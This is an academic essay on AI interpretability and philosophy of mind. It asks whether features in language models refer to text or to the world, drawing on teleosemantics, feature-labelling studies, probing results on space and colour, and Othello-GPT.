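Evidence about what activates a feature and evidence about how the model uses it can support each other. In a 2020 paper on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues gathered both kinds for curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. For the first kind, they generated images and collected photographs that strongly activated each neuron, and both contained curves. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves, and rotated images to check that as one detector became less active, the detector for the next angle took over. For the second kind, they followed the connections to later neurons and found that these responded to things involving curves, such as circles and spirals.

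Together, these results make it unlikely that the neurons detect something that merely accompanies curves in photographs. They don't settle whether the neurons represent a curved line in the image or the curved edge of an object. Later neurons receive the same activity in both cases, and a circle detector can use it whether the circle is a wheel or a pattern on a shirt.

For language models, most automatic labels rely on the input side alone. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared such labels with two kinds of output-side label. One is based on the vocabulary items that a feature's direction most directly promotes, and the other on the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature. They ran two tests on every label:

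- In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first set activated the feature more on average.
- In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and, separately, two random ones. A language model then had to pick out which of the three sets of generated text fitted the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

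Input-side labels generally did better on the input test and output-side labels on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence did best overall. In most current catalogues, a label is therefore a better guide to when a feature is active than to what it does, so someone who uses labels to choose a feature for steering may choose a poor one.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input-side and output-side labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output-side label was a more general version of the input-side label, and for another 23%, the labels described different but compatible aspects of the feature. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it promotes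 the concept of war. Combining the two, they describe the feature as promoting war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

That describes well what the feature does, but it doesn't mean that the feature refers to war. A smoke alarm responds to smoke by making a noise, and nobody concludes that it represents noise. The business feature could represent fierce competition, with the word "war" as the network's response to it. It could also work more like an instruction to write about war, in which case its content would be something for the network to bring about. Yetman distinguishes representations that are supposed to fit the world from those that the world is supposed to fit, and gives an account only of the former. If a feature describes something, the inputs that activate it are the natural place to look for its referent, and its effects on the output show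 whether the network treats that referent as the label implies. If a feature works like an instruction, its effects on the output are the first place to look for what it represents.

Output-side labels are also biased towards words. The "fear" feature would be labelled with fear words whichever candidate referent was correct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that such methods may work poorly for features that are hard to put into words, such as a token's position in the text.

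Input-side labels depend on which texts the researchers collected. Some features seem "dead" because nothing in the collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output side of 1,850 such features to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the features in one part of the model and 9% in another. A surprising output-side label can therefore be a reason to look for activating texts that the collection missed.

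### Is misrepresentation needed?

Yetman does not require Harding's third criterion. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Yetman argues that some internal states of language models meet all four conditions, such as those that carry information about the board in Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games.

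Yetman objects to the third criterion, which makes the possibility of error a condition of representing. Harding holds that correct representations help to explain a system's successes and incorrect ones its failures. Yetman replies that this depends on how the system uses them. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with a map that shows only the highways correctly as with a perfect map. Since neither accuracy nor error explains anything on its own, Yetman sees no reason for the criterion.

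Harding has a good reply, at least in the later version of her paper. In the first version, from June 2023, she wrote that "it is precisely misrepresentation which explains its failure on a particular input", and the driver with the reversed map is a counterexample. In the later version, she calls misrepresentation only "one source of failure" and adds that errors usually, but not always, make performance worse. The criterion requires only that error be possible. Yetman's second map meets it because it misrepresents the side streets.

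The same map is a harder case for Harding's test. Correcting the side streets would not help a driver who stays on the highways, so the test would find no misrepresentation. Harding can answer that representation is relative to a task, and that for highway driving the map does not represent side streets, because the driver does not use them. Yetman anticipates this answer and objects that it makes representations explain too little, since a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city. Testing a feature on a wide range of tasks would reduce the disagreement, because errors that make no difference on one task may affect performance on another.

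Yetman wants to establish whether language models have representations, and deliberately leaves open whether these are about text or the wider world. An account with that purpose can leave out the possibility of error more safely than one meant to decide what a feature refers to. Without the possibility of error, nothing obvious rules out the content "text of the kind that activates this feature", which fits everything the network does with the feature.

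Harding's criterion excludes that content, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining candidates sets the standard for error. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that follows the shape-and-face algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as the same. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair, but it perfectly matches a slightly different algorithm with an exception for the pair, and by that standard it makes no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, with "same, or this odd pair" in place of "horse, or cow on a dark night".

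They give two possible reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm. It may better predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, or the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. Once developers have stopped changing a language model's weights, the most obvious place to look for such correction is its training.

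## Function fixed by training

An organ can malfunction only if there is something it is supposed to do. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because animals still have pineal glands as a result of the help that melatonin from earlier ones gave. Teleosemantics extends this idea to representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys theories in which an internal state's content depends on a function that evolution or learning gave to the state or to the mechanisms around it. On these theories, the state misrepresents when it is active but the condition that this function calls for is absent.

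Training could play the same role for a language model, and so provide a standard for error that use alone does not. But philosophers developed the theory for animals, and they still disagree about some very simple animals.

### The frog and the bacteria

A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In the wild, many such things are flies, but the frog would also snap at a pellet thrown past it. The same state of its visual system is active in both cases. The frog is wrong about the pellet if that state represents flies or food, but right if it represents something small, dark and moving.

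Dretske's bacteria raise the same problem with a simpler mechanism. They live in the ocean and need surroundings with little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the oxygen-poor sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this is one only if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Evolutionary history does not settle which function they have, because the magnets indicated low oxygen by indicating the field. Dretske therefore went on to require an ability to learn new cues.

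Ruth Millikan defines a state's content by starting from the mechanism that uses the state, which she calls the consumer. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the usual way on the past occasions that explain why it exists. The mechanism that controls a frog's tongue has the job of feeding the frog, so the state it uses means "frog food here, now". On Millikan's theory, the state represents the food rather than the light reaching the retina, because the light does not feed the frog.

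Karen Neander determines what the frog's visual state means from the mechanism that produces it. Evolution cannot have selected the frog's visual system for a sensitivity it never had, and nothing in that system responds to nutritional value. The state therefore means "something small, dark and moving". Neander adds that the content is the object rather than the retinal image, because the visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

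For Nicholas Shea, function depends on which outcomes selection or learning has stabilised. Williams applies this to frogs, explaining that they still snap at small dark things because those things have tended to be flies, or nutritious, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. Shea also requires an outcome to be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs.

Applying these rules to the bacteria as well gives the following verdicts.

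| Theorist | What fixes content | Frog | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | The function of indicating something, in a system that can learn new cues | Nothing determinate, if the detector is innate | Nothing determinate |
| Millikan | The condition that the consumer's success depends on | Food | Low oxygen |
| Neander | The cause that the producer has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving | Magnetic north |
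| Shea | The condition that explains why the behaviour became stable | A fly, or food | Perhaps nothing, since they have only one kind of input |

Neander's bacteria may still be wrong about the bar magnet, because responding to the local field was a means of responding to the Earth's.

Paul Pietroski's 1992 story about an invented animal, the kimu, makes the disagreement between Millikan and Neander easier to judge. In the story, a mutation gives these colour-blind creatures a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state means "no predators here", while on Neander's it means "red". Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would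 go to it. Millikan accepts the result and replies that what causes a representation need not be what it represents.

### What next-token training rewards

The first stage of a language model's training, called pre-training, consists of predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. That suggests an argument against worldly content:

1. A feature's content is the condition that explains why training kept the feature.
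2. Pre-training rewards only a match with the next token.
3. So the condition that explains why pre-training kept a feature is always a fact about text.
4. So the features of a model trained only in this way refer to facts about text.

The mathematics of training supports premise 2. The model gives every possible token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. The loss L, which training tries to reduce, is −log p for the token that actually came next. Let yᵢ be 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and let a be a feature's activity. Then

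∂L/∂a = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∂sᵢ/∂a.

A negative value means that more activity would have reduced the loss, so training adjusts the weights to make the feature more active on inputs like this one. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Poland is", and the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.6. If the next word is "Warsaw", the error term pᵢ − yᵢ for "Warsaw" is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. A feature that adds 2 to the score of "Warsaw" per unit of activity, and nothing to any other score, gets a value of −0.4 × 2 = −0.8, so training strengthens it. If the passage comes from a novel in which Kraków is the capital and the next word is "Kraków", the error term for "Warsaw" is 0.6 and the same feature gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so training weakens it, regardless of which city is actually Poland's capital.

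Premise 1 requires gradient descent to be the kind of process that creates functions. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one network, whereas natural selection works on a population of competing variants. Most versions of the theory can accept this difference, since Dretske, Papineau and Shea all allow learning to create functions. Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect physical copy of Davidson that forms by accident, raises a harder problem. Without a history, Swampman's states have no functions and, on the standard theories, no content. The same would apply to a network whose weights came from a random number generator but happened to match those of a trained model. Its "fear" feature would respond to the same passages and have the same effects under steering as the trained model's, but it would refer to nothing. So if premise 1 is true, experiments on a finished network cannot establish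 what a feature refers to without evidence about how the feature arose.

The step to 3 is weak. Natural selection rewards only reproduction in the same sense, but nobody concludes that the frog's visual state is about offspring. The state's content comes from whatever explains how it helped frogs reproduce. Likewise, pre-training rewards matching tokens, but that doesn't settle what explains how a feature helped the model match them. The "fear" feature might have helped because fear words tend to follow other fear words. Or it might have helped because frightened characters run, hide and whisper, and a network that tracks who is frightened predicts those words better.

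In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar case for models that learn to predict legal moves in a board game. The training records contain only moves, but which moves are legal depends on the position, so training may favour internal states that track the board. More generally, the regularities in text exist partly because of regularities in the world. For example, people write "Warsaw" after "The capital of Poland is" because Warsaw is the capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière present this argument from pre-training tentatively, and consider it most plausible in domains with strict rules.

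A difference between the frog and the language model limits this reply. A fly and a pellet can look the same to the frog, but only the fly feeds it, so the reward depends on the distal property even when the cue is the same. Similarly, following the same magnetic pull saves or kills the bacteria depending on how much oxygen lies at the end of it. Pre-training has no comparable feedback from the world, so a tenant and a novelist who write the same message change the weights in the same way if they continue it in the same words.

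The argument therefore succeeds only against some contents. It gives no reason to think that features represent only particular words. A character's fear and a position on a board help determine how a text continues, so a text that continues as though the character were calm counts against a feature that was tracking her fear. But pre-training cannot favour "the writer is afraid" over "this is how a frightened writer writes", or "Warsaw is the capital" over "people write as though Warsaw were the capital". Someone who thinks features represent the world itself can appeal to the causal chain that led to the text, but then has to explain why a feature represents the start of that chain and not a later step.

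Philosophers would also apply the theory differently to the same feature. In a language model, the consumers of the "fear" feature are the later layers, and in pre-training their job is to predict tokens. On Millikan's approach, the feature would refer to an upcoming expression of fear, because their success depends most directly on that. Neander would ask what the earlier layers have the function of responding to. This could be fear words, or it could be a character's fear, if the layers responded to the words as a means of responding to the fear.

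Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based account in detail to one algorithm that produces word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network encodes words. Mallory concludes that an embedding's descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which the word appears, so an embedding for "coconut" would describe the text around that word, not the fruit. Mallory also classes embeddings as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe something and direct a response to it. The result does not automatically apply to a direction in a middle layer of a large language model, because embedding algorithms are much simpler than such models and Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features.

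### If Poland's capital moved

Williams uses an imaginary case to show that whether a model's answer is wrong depends on the model's task. In it, Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and the model, which nobody retrains, still answers "Warsaw". The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people also complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". If the model's task is to name the capital, its answer is now wrong, and so is most people's. If its task is to predict what people write, its answer is as good as before, because the statistics of the language have hardly changed.

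If a hoax convinced everyone that Poland's capital had moved, "Warsaw" would still be a correct statement but would be a poor prediction. The network could be the same inside in all of these situations, so we cannot tell from its present workings which of its answers are errors.

Williams proposes to determine a model's task by asking what stabilised its behaviour. In pre-training, every update depended on the probability of the words, so it made no difference whether the most likely continuation of a sentence was false. A model with only this training has the task of predicting text, and "Warsaw" still counts as a success. Many chatbots then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. The people may be instructed to prefer answers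 that are helpful, honest and harmless. Since the truth of an answer can now affect whether training reinforces it, Williams argues that such a model can acquire the task of giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" is an error.

The task of the whole system does not determine what each feature represents. A model that only predicts text could still represent the real capitals of countries as a step towards its predictions. When continuing a speech by someone who is bad at geography, it might first work out the right capital and then change it to a wrong one. Alternatively, it might use only facts about which names occur together.

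Williams suggests a test using countries whose capital may not be the city most often mentioned with them. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust the relevant activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the patterns of co-occurrence, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Performance has to be measured by how well the model predicts text across many contexts if it is purely pre-trained, and by how many of its answers are true if its task is to give true answers. Counting true answers would be the wrong measure for a purely pre-trained model because its training did not set that standard.

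### Feedback from outside the text

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world depends on fine-tuning. They hold that a state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of intermediaries, and selection or learning kept the state because it carried that information. They argue that text can provide the chain, since people also know about quarks and ancient cities only through instruments, books and other people's reports. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy can then provide the selection.

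One difficulty is that raters can reward only what looks true to them. If Poland's capital had moved shortly before the ratings, raters who had missed the news would still have reinforced "Warsaw". The reward model is a further step from the facts, because it scores the text of an answer without checking it against the world. So training may have kept a feature because raters accepted the answers it helped produce, rather than because those answers were true. A defender can reply that raters accept many answers because the answers are true, and that a function does not require perfect reliability. Millikan, for example, requires only that the match held often enough to benefit the consumer. Although this reply is good for capital cities, it is poor for subjects on which raters share a misconception.

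Automatic checks don't depend on a rater's beliefs. When developers reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests or getting a sum right, the reward depends on the result, however convincing the answer looks. Such training provides something like the frog's stomach, but only for the properties that the check measures. It does little to connect a "fear" feature to real fear. Ordinary ratings of a chatbot's replies wouldn't make that connection either, because the raters see only the user's message. Training would need some later sign of whether the user had been in danger.

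Most features presumably form in pre-training and carry over into fine-tuning. Whether they can acquire new functions then depends on how much their earlier history counts. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that evolution selected for flight, yet flight is no longer their function. Some philosophers therefore base functions on recent selection, including selection that merely maintains a trait. On this view, a feature that arose because it helped predict text could come to represent a fact about the world if fine-tuning kept it because it helped the model answer truthfully. Researchers would have to show that fine-tuning kept the feature for this reason and didn't just leave it unchanged.

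Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels if its training rewarded nothing more. Similarly, attaching a finished language model to a robot gives the model's states no new content. They regard newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics as better candidates, because their training combines perception and action and preserves at least some internal states because they help the robot succeed. When a language model uses an external memory and runs code, it is unclear whether the content belongs to the model, to one component or to the whole system. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training so unlike ours may produce contents that match no human concept, in which case "fear" and "fear words" could both be wrong labels.

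### The octopus and inherited reference

The best-known case against worldly content is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and, without knowing any English, learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Its replies seem sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn what words mean.

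The octopus argument relied partly on a prediction that the octopus would fail when the islander asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Chatbots now answer questions like that plausibly, so the argument has to rest on the intuition that even perfect replies would be empty. As Williams notes, the argument is also strictly about understanding a language, which is different from having internal states that represent things.

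Teleosemantics can explain the intuition and suggests how to change the case. While the octopus only listens, it can improve only at predicting signals, as a model does in pre-training. Suppose instead that the islander builds what the octopus describes and reports whether it worked, and that the octopus revises its methods after each failure. The properties of coconuts then affect which of its internal states survive. The octopus still receives only signals, but they now include reports on the results of its advice. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, would not accept this as enough. On that view, grounding belongs to organisms, which encounter the world as something that matters to them, and language coordinates with this connection but does not create it.

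Another response to the octopus example does not rely on training. A person can refer to Aristotle without having met him, by using the name as others use it. Cappelen and Dever (2021) and Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) defend externalist views on which a language model's words may refer in the same way, through deference to the speakers they came from. "Warsaw" in a chatbot's answer would then refer to the city whatever the training objective was.

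Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that deference cannot replace a speaker's intentions. In their example, if Sita mistakes a cricket bat for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", she has said something false, even though everyone around her would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, because her intention determines which kind of bat her sentence is about. If she is repeating a sentence she overheard, without knowing which kind was meant, the original speaker's intention determines it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, so nothing determines what their sentences mean.

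Deference looks less straightforward here than in Sita's case, because a model's use of "bat" draws on many earlier speakers who meant different things by it. But the model may process the two senses differently. If a feature for flying mammals was active when the model wrote the sentence, and the rest of the text would have changed without that feature, then something inside the model distinguished the two readings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could deny that this amounts to an intention, and they may be right.

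Neither side of this dispute settles what features refer to. Words in a shared language can inherit their reference from other speakers, but the "fear" direction is not a word and no community of speakers uses it, so it cannot inherit reference this way. Even if a model's outputs were meaningless, the features behind them could still have content, since a frog's visual state can have content without any intention to communicate.

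### Errors a system can detect

Theories that base content on past learning have trouble accounting for learners that make mistakes, as Dretske's early requirement of certainty showed. Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that relaxing this requirement creates a different problem. If an imperfect match is enough, a bird's state matches "housefly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck" to different degrees, and learning reinforces all three matches.

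Buckner instead defines a state's content by the direction of learning, as whatever property error-correction makes the state systematically likely to indicate better, if learning revises it at all. Suppose an animal's DUCK state becomes active in front of a plastic decoy. From past experience the animal expects quacking and feathers, so their absence is evidence of a mistake. It may then give more weight to quacking and less to shape, without being told that the object was not a duck. If revisions like this keep making the state better at indicating real ducks, then on Buckner's account the state represented ducks all along, even when the decoy fooled the animal.

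Buckner's account reverses the importance of the two stages of training, next-token prediction and human feedback. He wants the learner to find its own errors by comparing predictions with what comes next, because a supervisor who supplies the right answers already does what a theory of content has to explain. Next-token prediction fits this well. Human feedback, which Williams relies on for content about the world, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière, looks more like the supervisor.

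Buckner's theory also suggests an experiment in which researchers follow the "fear" feature through the copies of a model that developers often save during training. If the feature gradually stopped responding to "I'm afraid the restaurant is fully booked" and began responding to the soldier who jokes before an attack, training would be shifting it from detecting the word "afraid" towards detecting a character's fear. But if the model learns only from text, its corrections also come only from text, so they could not teach the feature to distinguish a writer's real fear from a perfect imitation.

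## Structural correspondence

A structural approach starts from the arrangement of many internal states, whereas information, use and training history each concern how one state relates to one condition. A single dot on a map is little help in locating a town, but the whole pattern of dots matches the layout of the country. Similarly, a "fear" feature might get its content from its place among the features for anger, relief and calm, if those features are related to one another as the emotions are. Some researchers find this approach promising for language models because a model could learn a pattern of relations from text, without contact with the things themselves.

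### Matching relations

A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to outside things that preserves relations. Let R be a relation among the states and S a relation among the things. A mapping f is a structural correspondence between them if, for every pair of states a and b,

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

Suppose three activations lie at 1, 3 and 4 along some direction, and the mapping f takes them to Cleopatra, Dante and Carl Sagan. Their order along the direction then matches the order in which these people died (30 BC, 1321 and 1996). Real matches are rarely perfect, so researchers usually measure how well distances between activations agree with distances between the things they map to.

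Such correspondences are too easy to find. The same three activations match any three people ordered by height, and twelve states spaced evenly around a circle match the months, the hours on a clock face and the notes of an octave. The definition becomes trivial if we can choose any relation, because we can then pair the states with any set of the same size and let R(a, b) hold exactly when S holds between the partners of a and b. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the structural condition on representation, but they concede that structure alone may not determine which of several matching networks a state refers to.

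Williams therefore adds two conditions from Shea's theory:

- Causal sensitivity: later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states. Neurons may differ slightly in hue, and the differences might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them.
- Success relevance: the system's success at its task must depend on how closely the internal relations match the outside ones. Distances between states of a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match does not help the frog to eat.

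Place cells in a rat's brain are the standard example of a structure that plausibly meets both conditions. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs this network while the rat stays still to find a short path to its goal. The route depends on the connections between cells, so a connection between cells for two places separated by a wall would produce a bad route.

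### Colours, places and capitals

Early studies of language models mostly measured the correspondence itself. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared colour words with colours. They took data in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and gave each of the 18 most common colour terms an average position in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look. They then put each term into 366 sentences of the form "I have a red skirt" and averaged the activations that BERT and two similar models produced.

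For BERT's best layer, the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities (Kendall's τ) was 0.24. This means that activations and colours agreed about 62% of the time on which of two colours is more like a third, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours, so the match was real, though weak. The correlation was almost as high, at 0.23, for fastText, which gives each word a single fixed list of numbers (a static vector) based on the words that tend to appear near it. BERT did somewhat better than fastText on a second test, which fitted a linear map from the words to the colours.

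Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside the Llama-2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates and each person's year of death. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for people, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For places within New York City, R² was only 0.36.

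Gurnee and Tegmark also pointed out a weakness in this evidence. If the model encodes only which country a place is in, the probe can learn where each country lies and still draw a good map. So they trained further probes, each leaving out one country. They measured error as the share of other places that a probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. The average error rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position, which they took as weak evidence that the model represents space and not just countries.

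A model's activations can match the structure of the world without the model using that match. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also looked for individual neurons that track place or time. They intervened on the model to check that these neurons affect its output, and took the results as strong evidence that it uses these features. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether models use a specific relation between activations, with capital cities as one case. When GPT2-Medium answers a question about Poland's capital, its provisional prediction is "Poland" until about two-thirds of the way through the network, where a layer adds a vector that changes it to "Warsaw". The researchers inserted this vector while the model was processing a meaningless sequence, "table mug free China" repeated, and the top prediction changed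 from "China" to "Beijing".

Across all countries, the intervention raised the correct capital on average from about tenth to third place in the model's predictions, and the capital came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the intervention had no real effect, perhaps because the model only weakly associated rarely mentioned countries with their capitals. The failure rate for US states was 20%. This is decent evidence of causal sensitivity to one relation, that of a country to its capital, at least for the countries where the intervention works.

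The step from a country to its capital may match a pattern in how people use the names, so Merullo and colleagues' result does not show that its success depends on a match with political geography. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, had already found the same step in static word vectors, where Paris − France + Italy is close to Rome. Merullo and colleagues also found no sign that language models use this step for relations that static vectors fail to capture, such as those in which one item has several partners.

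Chen and colleagues came closer to testing success relevance in 2023, in an experiment that Williams describes. They moved a model's activations for a city towards or away from the values that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates. Moving them away made the model much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them closer made it slightly better. They did not run the same test with a structure based on which words occur together, so the results don't show which match the model was using.

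### Maps from word counts

All these findings have a rival explanation, in which the activations mirror the statistics of words and the statistics of words mirror the world. If f maps activations to words, g maps words to things, and both preserve the relevant relations, then g(f(a)), which maps an activation a to a thing, preserves them too. The activations would then match the world even if only their match with words explained the model's success.

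Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived several of the known maps from word counts alone. They start from how much more often two words i and j occur near each other than chance would predict:

M(i, j) ≈ log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ].

Simple embedding algorithms learn the strongest patterns in the table of these values. For the months, the value depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so January is to February as June is to July. The researchers prove that the strongest patterns in such a table are a sine wave and a cosine wave, which put month t at

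(cos 2πt/12, sin 2πt/12),

up to an overall scale. These points form a circle with December next to January, and researchers had found the same circle inside large language models. The same reasoning predicts a curve for historical years and coordinates that a linear probe can read. For the US states, the researchers assumed only that states co-occur more often the closer they are, and this roughly reproduced the main patterns in a language model's activations.

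Deleting every co-occurrence of one month with another did not remove the circle. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of such words is enough to put the months in order. This result supports the rival explanation, since a network does not need to work out anything about calendars to produce the circle. But the time of year is also part of the explanation. People write "ski" near "December" because they ski in winter, and the season is the hidden variable behind all these word counts. The circle's correspondence with real seasons is therefore not a coincidence, although a model may benefit only from the circle's correspondence with words.

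In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested static vectors on the same places and people that Gurnee and Tegmark used, with the same kind of probe. One set, GloVe, has a vector for each word, so he averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Another set has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name have separate vectors.

| What the probe reads | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² |
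|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Some of the clues have little to do with geography. For example, the vectors for eastern places tend to be closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for western places tend to be closer to the names of American universities.

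Barenholtz also shows why a high R² is weak evidence of a map. A predictor that knew only which country each place was in, and always guessed that country's average position, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. When he left a whole continent out of the probe's training, the probe did worse on that continent than guessing the average, whichever set of vectors or activations it used. This weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's result from leaving out countries, since a probe can partly infer a missing country's position from its neighbours.

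Llama-2 contains some geography that GloVe's word vectors cannot account for. Barenholtz removed everything in its activations that a linear model could predict from the country, and a new probe could still partly order the places within each country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the remaining structure shared with GloVe lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. The geography that remains could be a real map or a richer record of how people use place names, and Barenholtz does not claim to know which. His largest model was also a tenth the size of Gurnee and Tegmark's largest. His results undermine the use of accurate probes as evidence for a world model, but they don't show that language models lack one.

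### Where words and facts diverge

To separate the two readings, researchers need cases where word associations conflict with the facts. Williams's proposed test with Sydney and Canberra has this form, and Barenholtz suggests looking for places that are not where their names and associations would put them. Saint-Pierre and Miquelon would be a good example, because the islanders speak French, pay in euros and vote in French elections, but the islands lie off the coast of Newfoundland. If a probe trained on other places put the islands near Brittany, that would suggest the model had learned word associations. If it put them near Canada, that would favour the view that the model had learned a map.

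The model would also have to use the position. Researchers could check this as Williams proposes for capitals, by adjusting the activations to fit the facts, then adjusting them to fit the word statistics, and comparing the results. No study described here has made this comparison.

Even a clear result would count only against a specific account of the word statistics, because a sufficiently detailed record of text, including sentences like "Saint-Pierre lies off Newfoundland", would put the islands in the right place. The general claim that a model's map came from text is therefore hard to refute, but it is a weak objection, since people learn much of their geography from text too. It becomes a serious rival explanation when it specifies which relations among words the model relies on, because it then predicts where the map will be wrong.

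### The board inside Othello-GPT

These questions are easier to study in a board game because researchers know every fact about its "world". In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The model received only lists of moves, such as "C5", without the rules or a board.

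The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another model on games that never began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This model made errors 0.02% of the time when tested on games that included the opening. Tracking the board would help with this task, because a move's legality depends on discs all over the board. The rules and a list of moves determine exactly one position, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, so the input contains enough information to work out the position.

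Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square on the Othello board was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, which was not much better than their results on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on the random network. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that a powerful probe might read the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself by applying the rules. The random network result makes this less likely, because the same kind of probe did much worse there even though some information about the moves was still present.

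The intervention is better evidence. The researchers chose a square and repeatedly adjusted the activations x by

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where B′ is the board with that one square changed, L measures how far the probe's output p(x) is from B′, and α is the step size. They did this at several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board. The model's predictions then shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. According to Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, the tests included boards that no legal game can produce, so the model could not have been recalling games from training.

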